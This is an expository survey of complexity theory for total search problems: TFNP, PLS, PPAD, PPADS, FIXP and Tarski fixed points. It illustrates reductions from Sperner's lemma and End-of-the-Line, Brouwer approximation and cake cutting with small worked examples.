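# The complexity of finding fixed points and equilibria: PPAD-complete problems and the case of Tarski fixed points

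## Search problems that always have a solution

A fixed point of a map f is a point x with f(x) = x. An equilibrium of a game is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Several classical theorems guarantee that fixed points and equilibria exist. Much of economic theory rests on these theorems, because once economists know that a market or a game has an equilibrium, it makes sense to ask what happens there. However, the proofs often give little help in determining how long it takes to find one. Since around 1990, computer scientists have studied this question using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or other resources needed to solve them.

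In this field, an algorithm is "fast" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the number of bits in the input. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions whose yes answers have a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class whose no answers have certificates. The standard example of an NP question is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether the variables of a Boolean formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A satisfying assignment is the certificate. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. That problem, SAT, colouring a map with three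 colours and tens of thousands of others all translate into each other, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for the rest. These problems are called NP-complete. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes that the two differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

### Total search problems

A SAT formula may have no satisfying assignment, but in fixed-point problems a theorem guarantees a solution, and the only difficulty is finding it. Factoring is similar. Robere notes in lecture slides that the question "does this number have a prime factor?" is boring, since the answer is yes for every whole number above 1, but much of cryptography has relied on the difficulty of finding the factor. Nautilus' *Computer Scientists Discover Limits of Major Research Algorithm* gives the example of a town with more people than houses, where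 everyone lives in a house and you have a phone book with all the names and addresses. Two people must share a house, but finding such a pair may take some searching.

*Proofs of Existence* (Buss, 2016) bases the formal definition on a relation R(x, y) between instances x and candidate solutions y. An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether R(x, y) holds, the length of each solution is at most some polynomial in the length of x, and every x has at least one solution. The task is to output any solution for a given x. TFNP ("total function nondeterministic polynomial") is the class of all such problems.

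Buss gives two facts that place TFNP between P and NP. First, if P = NP, then every TFNP problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm builds a solution bit by bit, checking at each step whether some solution begins with the bits chosen so far, which is an NP question. Second, if every TFNP problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, then every problem in NP ∩ coNP is in P. Each instance of such a problem has either a certificate for yes or a certificate for no, so finding a certificate of either kind is a total search problem, and solving it answers the question.

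By the first fact, a proof that a TFNP problem takes more than polynomial time would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody knows how to do. For now, we can therefore only argue that finding an equilibrium is hard by showing that it is at least as hard as other problems that many people have tried and failed to solve quickly.

### Reductions, and why NP-completeness is out of reach

Such comparisons use reductions. A reduction from a search problem A to a search problem B consists of two polynomial-time algorithms. The first turns an instance of A into an instance of B, and the second turns any solution of that B-instance into a solution of the original A-instance. A fast algorithm for B therefore gives one for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

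*On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity* (Megiddo and Papadimitriou, 1991) shows why no total search problem, including finding an equilibrium, can be NP-complete unless NP = coNP. Suppose that SAT reduced to some total problem B. The forward algorithm would turn a formula into an instance of B, and the backward algorithm would turn any solution of that instance into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict that none exists.

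Because B is total, the B-instance of an unsatisfiable formula still has a solution y, and y is short. Anyone given y can recompute the B-instance from the formula, check that y solves it, and run the backward algorithm, which returns "no satisfying assignment". The reduction is correct for every formula and every solution, so y is a certificate of unsatisfiability. Every unsatisfiable formula has such a certificate and SAT is NP-complete, so NP would equal coNP.

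Hardly anyone expects that. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof that none of the 2^m assignments to m variables works. The argument does not apply to ordinary NP-complete problems, because a reduction between those maps an unsatisfiable formula to an instance with no solution, which leaves no solution to use as a proof of unsatisfiability.

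Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of the Parity Argument* (1994), thought it unlikely that TFNP has complete problems. A natural candidate would take as input a checking program and an instance for that program. But one cannot tell from a program's text whether every instance has a solution, and nobody knows how to list exactly the programs for which this holds. Researchers have instead divided TFNP by the reason a solution exists. PPAD, for instance, contains the problems in which a solution exists because a directed path that starts somewhere must also end somewhere.

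PLS, short for polynomial local search, gathers those in which a solution exists because a bounded quantity cannot improve for ever. An instance describes a finite set of candidates, each with a whole-number value and some neighbours. In the definition used by Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, polynomial-time algorithms must be able to

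- produce a candidate to start from,
- recognise a candidate and compute its value,
- confirm that no neighbour of a candidate has a higher value, or else find a neighbour that does.

A solution is any local optimum, meaning a candidate that no neighbour beats. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan sit round a table in that order, and each has quarrelled with the people on either side. A host wants to split them between two rooms to separate as many of the four quarrelling pairs as possible, and moves one person at a time. With all four in one room, the value (the number of separated pairs) is 0. Moving Ann to the other room separates two pairs, and then moving Cat there separates all four. But if the host starts with Ann and Ben in one room and Cat and Dan in the other, the value is 2, and any single move leaves it at 2. That split is a local optimum, so it counts as a solution even though a better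 split exists.

Four people need few moves. But if the quarrels have weights written in binary, the value can be exponentially large in the length of the input. The fact that the value rises at every move then gives only an exponential bound on the number of moves. The same is true of the example in Nautilus, where a traveller shortens a tour by swapping two consecutive cities until no swap helps.

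### The theorems of Brouwer, Nash and Tarski

By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in k-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. Intervals, discs and cubes are examples of such sets. Take f(x) = x²/2 + 1/4 on the interval from 0 to 1. Since f(0) = 1/4 lies above the line y = x and f(1) = 3/4 lies below it, the graph must cross the line, which it does at x = 1 − 1/√2, about 0.293. Etessami and colleagues use this map to show that a fixed point can be irrational, in which case an algorithm cannot write it exactly as a fraction. An algorithm can instead be asked for an ε-approximate fixed point, which is a point x where f(x) and x differ by at most ε in each coordinate. Such a point may still lie far from every true fixed point.

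Nash proved in 1950, using Brouwer's theorem, that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Without randomising, some games have none. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins Bob's penny if the coins match, and Bob wins hers if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better to show the other side, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If either player tosses a fair coin, both win nothing on average whatever the other does. So when both toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing, and this is an equilibrium.

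Tarski's theorem of 1955 assumes that a map preserves order instead of assuming that it is continuous. It holds for every complete lattice, an ordered set in which any collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The case that matters for computation is the grid [n]^k, whose points have k coordinates, each a whole number from 1 to n. For two points x and y, x ≤ y means that no coordinate of x is larger than the same coordinate of y. A map f from the grid to itself is monotone if x ≤ y always implies f(x) ≤ f(y). By Tarski's theorem, every monotone map has a fixed point, even if it sends neighboring points far apart.

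When n = k = 2, the grid consists of the four points (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). Suppose a monotone map swaps (1,2) and (2,1), so that neither is a fixed point. Since (1,1) lies below both of them, its image must lie below both of their images, (2,1) and (1,2). The only such point is (1,1), so (1,1) is a fixed point. Similarly, (2,2) is a fixed point because it is the only point above both (1,2) and (2,1).

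Etessami and colleagues reduce the continuous case to the grid case. For example, let h be a nondecreasing map from the interval [0, 1] to itself, and suppose that we want an ε-approximate fixed point. Let m be 1/ε rounded up. The forward algorithm builds a map g on the whole numbers 0 to m, where g(i) is m·h(i/m) rounded to the nearest whole number. Rounding preserves order, so g is monotone. If g(i) = i, then m·h(i/m) is within 1/2 of i. Dividing by m shows that h(i/m) is within 1/(2m) of i/m, and 1/(2m) is less than ε, so the backward algorithm only has to return i/m. Large grids are the interesting ones because the side length corresponds to 1/ε, so a smaller ε requires a larger grid.

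### Two ways to hand over a map

A two-dimensional grid with side 2^20 has about a trillion points, too many to list the map's value at each one in the input. *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games* (Dang, Qi and Ye, 2020) compares two ways to represent the map without such a list. In the oracle model, the algorithm queries a point x and receives f(x), and it has no other information about f. Complexity is measured by the number of queries. In the polynomial function model, the input contains a program that computes f in polynomial time, or equivalently a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The paper gives the example of a number's parity. There are 2^m numbers of m bits, but a circuit can compute parity from the last bit alone.

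In the oracle model, people can prove lower bounds outright. To show that an algorithm needs many queries, they can choose the values of f as the queries arrive, as long as some legitimate map fits all of them. That map may have no small circuit. Moreover, when f is given by a circuit, an algorithm can examine the gates and how they fit together as well as evaluate the circuit. For both reasons, a lower bound on queries does not imply a lower bound on running time when the circuit is part of the input.

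A result of Etessami and colleagues about least fixed points shows how much the oracle model and the polynomial function model can differ. Consider maps on the numbers 0 to 2^m that fix the top number and send every other x either to itself or to x + 1. All these maps are monotone. In the oracle model, an algorithm that gets x + 1 for every smaller x it tries must try all 2^m of them to confirm that the top number is the least fixed point, since any number it has not tried could be fixed. In the polynomial function model, take a Boolean formula in m variables, read each x below 2^m as an assignment, and let f(x) = x exactly when x satisfies the formula. The least fixed point is then below 2^m exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so finding it is NP-hard. This is strong evidence that the problem is difficult, but if P = NP, it has a fast algorithm in this model. The bound of 2^m queries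 in the oracle model holds whether or not P = NP.

Algorithms carry over more easily, since one can answer each query by evaluating the circuit. But an algorithm that makes few queries may still be slow, because the oracle model doesn't count the computation between queries. For contraction maps, which bring points closer together, Chen, Li and Yannakakis found an algorithm that makes polynomially many queries even when the dimension is not fixed. Etessami and colleagues explain that it keeps track of an exponential amount of information to decide where to query next, and the known ways of running it take exponential time.

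### Counting the input

Writing down one coordinate takes about log n bits, so a point of the grid [n]^k takes about k log n bits. A polynomial-time algorithm for a problem on this grid therefore runs in time polynomial in k and log n, and in the size of the circuit if the input includes one. An algorithm that goes through n values one by one takes time exponential in log n, since n = 2^(log n).

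Two simple methods for finding Tarski fixed points illustrate this effect. One starts at the bottom corner and applies f repeatedly, which takes at most k(n − 1) steps. The other is a recursive binary search that uses on the order of (log n)^k queries. The table sets n = 2^20, so log n = 20, and ignores constant factors. Its last row gives a genuinely polynomial quantity for comparison.

| | k = 2 | k = 20 |
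|---|---|---|
| Bits to write a point, k log n | 40 | 400 |
| Points in the grid, n^k | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2.6 × 10^120 |
| Climbing, k(n − 1) | 2.1 million | 21 million |
| Binary search, (log n)^k | 400 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Square of the bits, (k log n)^2 | 1,600 | 160,000 |

Binary search works very well in two dimensions, but in twenty it needs about 10^26 queries, which would take over three billion years at a billion queries a second. Climbing is manageable in both columns only because 2^20 is a modest number, and each bit added to the coordinates doubles the maximum number of steps. With k = 2 and n = 2^100, a point still takes only 200 bits, but the climb can run to more than 10^30 steps, while binary search needs about (log n)^2 = 10,000 queries.

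So (log n)^k is polynomial for each fixed k, with k as the exponent. When k is part of the input, no single exponent will do. Let k and log n both equal m: a point then takes m² bits, while (log n)^k is m^m, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of m². Better algorithms than binary search exist. *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (2026)

 describes the first in which the exponent of log n grows only logarithmically with k. That is still not polynomial, and in the oracle model it cannot become so for deterministic algorithms: by *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds* (2026), no single exponent of log n is enough for all fixed dimensions. Since that is a bound on queries, it leaves open what an algorithm can do with the circuit in front of it.

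### The open question about Tarski fixed points

When the map is given as a circuit, deciding whether it is non-monotone is NP-complete. Etessami and colleagues therefore define the Tarski problem to accept either a fixed point or a violation of monotonicity, which is a pair of points x ≤ y for which f(x) ≤ f(y) fails. A map with no fixed point must have a violation, so the problem is total, and both kinds of output are easy to check.

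Dang and colleagues ended their paper by conjecturing that this problem is PPAD-complete in the polynomial function model when the dimension is variable. The dimension has to be variable because Tarski has a polynomial-time algorithm in every fixed dimension, whereas finding Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete already in two dimensions. Etessami and colleagues proved that the Tarski problem belongs to both PPAD and PLS. It remains to find a reduction from every problem in PPAD to Tarski, or a good reason to think that there is none. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Etessami and colleagues still listed hardness for even smaller classes inside PPAD as open. A fast algorithm would be as welcome as a proof of hardness because, as Chen, Li and Yannakakis note in *The Mystery Deepens* (2026), it would also solve parity games, mean-payoff games and the stochastic games of Condon and Shapley,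 all longstanding open problems.

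## Sperner's lemma and the class PPAD

Every problem in PPAD ("polynomial parity argument on a directed graph") reduces to a single problem about paths in a very large graph. The Tarski problem belongs to PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete if and only if that path problem reduces to it. Papadimitriou (1994) introduced the class in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs* and proved that a problem based on Sperner's lemma, a result about coloured triangles that implies Brouwer's theorem, is PPAD-complete.

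### End-of-the-Line

Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, defines an instance of End-of-the-Line by two Boolean circuits S and P, each with m input bits and m output bits. The nodes of the graph are the 2^m strings of m bits. S(x) is the proposed successor of node x, and P(x) is its proposed predecessor. An edge runs from x to y if the proposals agree, meaning that S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Each node therefore has at most one edge in and one edge out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated nodes. The all-zero string, written 0 below, must satisfy P(0) = 0 ≠ S(0), which rules out any edge into it. A solution is a node x for which one of these holds:

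- P(S(x)) ≠ x, so no edge leaves x and a path ends there.
- S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0, so no edge enters x and a path other than the given one starts there.

For an example, take m = 3 and read the eight strings as the numbers 0 to 7.

| Node x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(x) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| P(x) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The graph has two paths, 0 → 4 → 2 and 3 → 5, and the cycle 6 → 7 → 6. Node 1 points only to itself. S(2) = 5, but no edge runs from 2 to 5 because P(5) = 3. The solutions are 2 and 5, where paths end, and 3, where a path starts.

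A solution always exists because the path that starts at 0 must end, and the node where it ends is a solution. The path cannot return to a node it has visited, because that node would then have one incoming edge too many. Since there are finitely many nodes, the path must end. (If P(S(0)) ≠ 0, it ends at 0, which is then a solution.) Checking a solution takes a few runs of the circuits, but finding one by following the path can take almost 2^m steps, which is about 10^30 for m = 100.

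A search problem belongs to PPAD if it reduces to End-of-the-Line in polynomial time, and it is PPAD-complete if End-of-the-Line also reduces to it. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, since PPAD problems might be easy even if P ≠ NP. Apart from later evidence from cryptography, the main reason to treat it as evidence of difficulty is that S and P can be any circuits, and general circuits seem hard for fast algorithms to analyse.

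### The end of one particular path

The proof that a solution exists identifies a particular one, the far end of the path from 0. End-of-the-Line also accepts any other endpoint, which appears to make the problem much easier. Papadimitriou proved that finding the far end of the path from 0 is as hard as any search problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The corresponding class of yes-or-no questions, PSPACE, contains NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger.

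The proof relies on Bennett's result that a reversible machine can carry out any such computation. A configuration of the machine is everything in its memory at one moment, and reversibility means that each configuration has at most one predecessor as well as at most one successor. If the configurations are the nodes of the graph, the path from the starting configuration runs through the entire computation and ends at the halting configuration, which contains the answer. The graph may have other endpoints, but they belong to computations that started from other configurations and do not help find this answer.

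The two questions also differ in how easily one can check an answer. In the example above, a few evaluations show that 2 and 5 are both ends of paths, but to learn that 2 is the end of the path from 0, you have to follow that path. Goldberg (2015) points out in *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions* that no efficient check of this is available in general. The argument that a total search problem can't be NP-complete unless NP = coNP needs such a check, so it doesn't apply to the question about one particular end.

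In an intermediate version, the task is to find any sink, a node with an edge in and none out. Node 3 in the example would no longer be a solution. The corresponding class, PPADS, contains PPAD, and nobody knows whether the two are equal. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, cite a 1998 result by Beame and colleagues that any proof of equality would have to use more than the circuits' input-output behaviour.

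### Walking through doors

Sperner's lemma concerns a triangle whose corners have the colours 0, 1 and 2, and which is divided into small triangles that meet edge to edge. Each remaining corner of the small triangles also gets one of the three colours, but a corner on a side of the big triangle must get one of the two colours at the ends of that side. The lemma states that at least one small triangle then has all three colours at its corners.

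We can treat the small triangles as rooms, and an edge as a door if its ends have colours 0 and 1. A room with all three colours has exactly one door. A room with colours 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1 has two, and every other room has none. The only doors to the outside lie on the side between corners 0 and 1, since no other side has both colours. There may be several, so Papadimitriou adds long, thin triangles along that side, each joining corner 1 to two neighbouring points on the side. The only door to the outside is then the single edge joining corner 0 to corner 1.

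The walk enters by that door and stops if it reaches a room with all three colours. Any other room it enters has exactly one other door, and the walk leaves through it. The walk can't go outside, because the only outer door is the one it came in by, and it can't re-enter a room, because that room would need a third door. It must therefore stop in a room with three colours. The added triangles have only the colours 0 and 1, so this room lies in the original triangle.

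In a small example, a triangle has corners (0,0), (0,2) and (2,0) with colours 0, 1 and 2, and the midpoints (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) of its sides have colours 1, 0 and 1. Connecting the midpoints divides the triangle into four rooms. The only outer door is the edge from (0,0) to (0,1), so no extra triangles are necessary. The walk enters the lower left room through this door, passes through the door between (1,0) and (0,1) into the middle room, and then goes through the door between (1,0) and (1,1) into the lower right room. It stops there because the corners of that room have all three colours.

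In the computational problem, the big triangle has side n and is divided into n² small triangles, and a circuit computes the colour of a point from its coordinates. With 100-bit coordinates, there are about 10^60 small triangles, too many to search one by one. The circuit must obey the restriction on the sides of the big triangle. Papadimitriou ensures this by having the circuit check each colour before outputting it and replace an illegal colour with a standard legal one.

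### Which way the walk goes

The walk connects the rooms in paths, but End-of-the-Line requires directed edges, and a program given one room in the middle of a path must be able to determine which neighbour comes next. Papadimitriou's rule is to go through each door with colour 0 on the right. Suppose you enter a room this way. If the third corner has colour 1, the other door joins it to the same 0, which is still on your right as you leave. If the third corner has colour 0, it replaces the old 0 on your right, and the 1 stays on your left. So a rule that uses only the colours of one room gives a consistent direction along the whole path.

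This completes the reduction. The nodes are the rooms, S and P return the next and previous rooms on the path, and the room behind the outer door is the given start. Every other endpoint is a room with all three colours. At these endpoints, the colours 0, 1, 2 run clockwise in a sink and anticlockwise in a source. Each path has one source and one sink, and the given start is a source without three colours, so there is exactly one more clockwise room than anticlockwise ones. Finding a clockwise room is a PPADS-complete problem called Positive Sperner.

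Without a direction, the walk would show only that the problem lies in PPA, the analogous class for undirected graphs. PPA contains PPAD, but no one knows whether the two classes are equal. On a Möbius strip, which has no consistent left and right, the corresponding Sperner problem is PPA-complete.

In three dimensions, the rooms are tetrahedra and the doors are triangular faces with colours 0, 1 and 2. A two-dimensional walk on the surface leads to the first door. Papadimitriou used this construction to show that the problem is in PPAD in every fixed dimension. *The Computational Complexity of the Housing Market* (2024) states the result with the dimension as part of the input.

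### Drawing a graph inside a cube

Proving hardness requires a reduction in the other direction, from an arbitrary instance of End-of-the-Line to a colouring. Papadimitriou gave one in three dimensions, using a cube divided into small cubes in place of the tetrahedron. The colouring uses four colours, 0 to 3, and a solution is a small cube whose corners include all four.

For a graph with 2^m nodes, the reduction cuts each side of the cube into 2^(3m) parts and gives nearly all points colour 0. The three faces that meet at the corner (1,1,1) get the colours 1, 2 and 3. That corner is the only place on the surface where these three colours meet in one small cube. From there, a thin tube with a radius of about ten grid steps leads into the interior. Its cross-section is a disc cut into three sectors, coloured 1, 2 and 3. The sectors meet along the tube's core, away from any point of colour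 0. On the outside of the tube, colour 0 touches at most two sectors at once, so no small cube along the tube has all four colours. Where the tube ends, its core meets the surrounding points of colour 0, which creates a small cube with all four colours.

The tubes trace the paths of the graph. Each node that has an edge gets a short tube near a vertical edge of the cube, and each pair of nodes (i, j) has a reserved place near a horizontal edge on the far side. If the graph has an edge from i to j, one straight tube runs from the end of i's tube to the place for (i, j), and another runs from there to the beginning of j's tube. The two edges of the cube are perpendicular and far apart, and the places along them are widely spaced, so the connecting tubes never come close to each other. The order of the sectors around the core gives each tube its direction, and the sectors turn gradually along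 a tube so that they match where tubes join.

The reduction must describe this picture by a small circuit that computes the colour of any point. This is possible because only a few tubes could pass near a given point, and its coordinates determine which. The circuit runs S and P to check whether the corresponding edges exist, and if the point lies in a tube, it computes the sector geometrically. Four-coloured cubes occur only where paths begin or end, except at the given start, so each yields a solution of End-of-the-Line. Three-dimensional Sperner is therefore PPAD-complete.

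### Crossings in the plane

This method fails in the plane because five points cannot all be connected in pairs without some lines crossing, and strips in the plane cannot pass over each other as tubes in space can. Chen and Deng (2006) report in *On the Complexity of 2D Discrete Fixed Point Problem* that Papadimitriou conjectured that the planar problem might not be PPAD-complete. They proved that it is, fifteen years after he posed the question.

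They let the lines cross and put a switch at every crossing. Suppose one line runs upwards and another runs from left to right. The switch removes the crossing point and turns the lines away from each other, so the line arriving from below now leaves to the right, and the line arriving from the left now leaves upwards. Every point still has at most one edge in and one edge out, and no endpoint has appeared or disappeared.

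Kontogiannis and colleagues use the same switch with a simpler drawing, which works well for the eight-node example. Node u is at the point (3u, 3u), and an edge from u to v runs horizontally to (3v, 3u) and then vertically to (3v, 3v). The edge 0 → 4 goes along the bottom to (12,0) and up to (12,12). The edge 3 → 5 goes from (9,9) to (15,9) and up to (15,15). The only crossing is between these two edges, at (12,9). After the switch, the line from 0 turns right there and ends at 5, and the line from 3 turns up to 4 and continues to 2. The paths were 0 → 4 → 2 and 3 → 5, and they are now 0 → 5 and 3 → 4 → 2.

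The switch changes the far end of the path from 0 but keeps the same set of endpoints. This is harmless in PPAD because any endpoint other than the given one counts as a solution. The switch also preserves which endpoints are sources and which are sinks, so Kontogiannis and colleagues can use it for PPADS. But it loses the information needed to find one particular end. Goldberg explains that in three dimensions, Papadimitriou's tubes keep the two ends of each path connected, which immediately implies that finding the end of the Sperner walk is PSPACE-complete. For the plane, Goldberg needed a different construction, which starts from logical formulas with quantifiers and arranges the strips so that their connections encode whether the formula is true. It shows that finding the end of the walk is PSPACE-complete there too.

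The last step is to colour the drawing. Points on a path get colour 0, points directly to its left get colour 1, and all others get colour 2, apart from adjustments near the given start and the boundary. Along the path, a row of 0s lies beside a row of 1s, with 2s on either side, and no small triangle has all three colours. At an endpoint, the border between the 0s and the 1s meets the 2s, creating a three-coloured triangle. Chen and Deng's version needs a triangle of side 2^(2m+5) for a graph with 2^m nodes. The newer drawing fits in a square of side 2^(m+5) because each row contains at most one outgoing line and each column at most one incoming line.

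### Dimension one, and very high dimensions

In one dimension the problem is easy. The points 0 to n lie in a row, each coloured 0 or 1, and the two ends have different colours. A solution is a pair of neighbours with different colours. Binary search checks the colour of the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different colours, and repeats until only two neighbours remain, which takes about log n steps.

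Halving also works in the plane, but it is much slower. The algorithm cuts the region in two and goes round the boundary of each half, counting the doors that lead in with 0 on the right and subtracting those that lead out. If the result is not zero, that half contains a solution. The algorithm must query every point on the boundary, and there are on the order of n of them in the plane, compared with two in one dimension. Deng, Qi and colleagues proved in *Discrete Fixed Points* that no method does essentially better in the oracle model, where the number of queries needed grows in proportion to n^(k−1) for each fixed dimension k of at least 2. With n = 2^20, a solution takes about twenty queries to find on a line and on the order of a million in the plane.

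These bounds come from long sides, but the problem is also hard when the sides are short and the dimension is high. Chen, Deng and Teng (2006), in *Computing Nash Equilibria*, proved that a discrete fixed-point problem of this type is PPAD-complete on a k-dimensional cube of side 7. They fold a long side back and forth into an additional dimension, and repeat this until every side is short.

A small square in the plane has only four corners, but a small cube in k dimensions has 2^k. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) notes that checking them all would take exponential time, so a small cube is not a suitable form of solution. StrongSperner, in the form that *Pure-Circuit* (2022) uses, asks for only k points instead. Each point x of the grid [n]^k has k signs. The i-th sign is plus if x_i = 1, minus if x_i = n, and free otherwise. A solution consists of k points, no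 two more than one step apart in any coordinate, such that for every i, the i-th sign is plus for at least one of the points and minus for at least one other.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, show that an older lower bound for Brouwer fixed points implies that this problem needs at least 2^(ck) queries, for some constant c > 0, even when the side length is constant. An earlier statement of the bound let the side length grow with the dimension. By contrast, on a grid of side 7, climbing from the bottom corner reaches a Tarski fixed point in at most 6k steps, so a proof that the Tarski problem is PPAD-complete can't use a grid with short sides. It would need both high dimension and long sides.

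Asking for fewer colours does not necessarily make the problem easier either. *Hardness of Approximate Sperner and Applications to Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2024) shows, by embedding planar instances in higher dimensions, that with k + 1 colours in k dimensions it is hard to find a cell with just three of them. The planar problem also remains a common starting point for new proofs. For example, *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) uses two-dimensional StrongSperner for a problem about advertising auctions.

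### Cutting a cake

A problem is not necessarily hard just because Sperner's lemma proves that a solution exists. Suppose three people want to cut a cake into three connected pieces so that nobody prefers another's piece. The lengths of the pieces add up to 1, so each way of cutting corresponds to a point in a triangle. Divide the triangle into small triangles, assign their corners to the three people so that every small triangle has one corner for each person, and colour each corner by the number of the piece its person would choose. On each side of the large triangle one piece is empty and nobody chooses it, so the colouring obeys Sperner's restriction. The lemma then guarantees a small triangle with three colours, where the three people choose different pieces from almost identical cuts. If preferences change only gradually with the cuts, any of these cuts leaves almost no envy when each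 person gets the piece they chose.

*Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) uses this kind of reduction to show that the approximate problem is in PPAD for every fixed number of people. *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations* (2026) reports that Hollender and Rubinstein found an efficient algorithm for four people who never mind getting more cake. The problem is already intractable for three people, however, if they may prefer a smaller piece to a larger one.

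The same paper proves PPAD-completeness for additive preferences, where the value of a piece is the sum of the values of its parts. When the input lists these values as step functions, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every fixed number of people. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, hardness for such inputs requires the number of people to grow. The number of cuts, which is the dimension of the Sperner problem, grows with it. Hardness for Tarski would also require variable dimension.

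## Brouwer fixed points

A search problem based on Brouwer's theorem needs a limit on how sharply the map can change. Otherwise, the map could move almost every point a long way and have nearly fixed points only in a region too small for any search to find. A map F from the cube [0,1]^k to itself is L-Lipschitz if F(x) and F(y) are never more than L times as far apart as x and y, where the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) defines the problem Brouwer, whose input is a circuit for an L-Lipschitz map F of the cube and a number ε. A solution is a point that F moves by at most ε.

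The Lipschitz condition also guarantees a short solution. Brouwer's theorem provides a true fixed point x*, which may be irrational. Rounding its coordinates gives a point x within δ of x*. F(x) is within Lδ of F(x*), which equals x*, so F moves x by at most (L + 1)δ. Rounding to within ε/(L + 1) is therefore accurate enough and takes about log((L + 1)/ε) bits per coordinate. An algorithm may be unable to check from the circuit whether F satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but this does not weaken the hardness results below, because the maps used in them satisfy it by construction.

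### Nearly fixed, or near a fixed point

*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of approximation. Solutions to the Brouwer problem are weak ε-fixed points, which the map moves by at most ε. A strong ε-fixed point lies within ε of a true fixed point. The rounding argument shows that a strong approximation is also a weak one, with an error at most L + 1 times as large. A weak approximation may not be a strong one. For example, the map F(x) = 0.999x on the interval from 0 to 1 moves the point 1 by only 0.001, but its only fixed point is 0.

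In this example, a smaller ε solves the problem. F is a contraction, since it multiplies every distance by β = 0.999. For any contraction with factor β < 1 and fixed point x*, |x − x*| ≤ |F(x) − x| + β|x − x*|, so |x − x*| ≤ |F(x) − x|/(1 − β). Here, a weak approximation that is 1,000 times as accurate is therefore also a strong approximation, and it requires only about ten extra bits. Etessami and Yannakakis use this bound to show that strong approximation is in PPAD for contractions that can be evaluated in polynomial time, as long as 1 − β is no smaller than exponentially small.

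For other maps, ε may have to be far smaller. Let F(x) = x − x^(2^m) on the same interval, where the only fixed point is again 0. With m = 10, F moves the point 1/2 by 2^−1024. An arithmetic circuit computes F with m multiplications and one subtraction, so the circuit is still small when m = 100, but the displacement at 1/2 then has about 2^100 zeros after the binary point. An ε small enough to rule out 1/2 would take exponentially many bits to write down.

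The useful kind of approximation depends on the application. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, gives the example of a population with k types of individuals, each of whom leaves a random number of offspring. The probabilities that the types die out form a fixed point of a map on the k-dimensional cube. If we start with every coordinate at 0 and apply this map repeatedly, the coordinates never decrease and never exceed 1. Their sum is therefore at most k, so at most k/ε steps can raise some coordinate by more than ε, and a weak ε-fixed point appears after at most k/ε steps.

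A point that the map F barely moves may still be far from the extinction probabilities. Suppose there is one type of individual, and each individual has two children or none with equal probability. Then F(x) = 1/2 + x²/2, and its only fixed point is 1, so the population dies out with certainty. But F moves 0.9 only to 0.905.

Etessami and Yannakakis report that, in the oracle model, no finite number of queries is enough to strongly approximate a fixed point of a Lipschitz map in general, while weak approximation takes a finite but exponential number. The exception is one dimension, where binary search converges to a true fixed point because the sign of F(x) − x indicates a side of x that contains one.

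### FIXP

Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP to capture the problem of finding true fixed points. It contains the search problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a continuous map computed by an algebraic circuit. The circuit's gates add, subtract, multiply, divide, or take the maximum or minimum of two numbers, and its constants are rational. The reduction may turn a fixed point into a solution only by selecting, rescaling and shifting coordinates, so that a good approximation of the fixed point gives a good approximation of the solution.

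Exact solutions can be irrational, so the problems in the corresponding approximation class, FIXP_a, require only a rational point within a given distance ε of an exact solution. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) proves that several problems about auctions with automated bidders are FIXP_a-complete. The original complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with three or more players.

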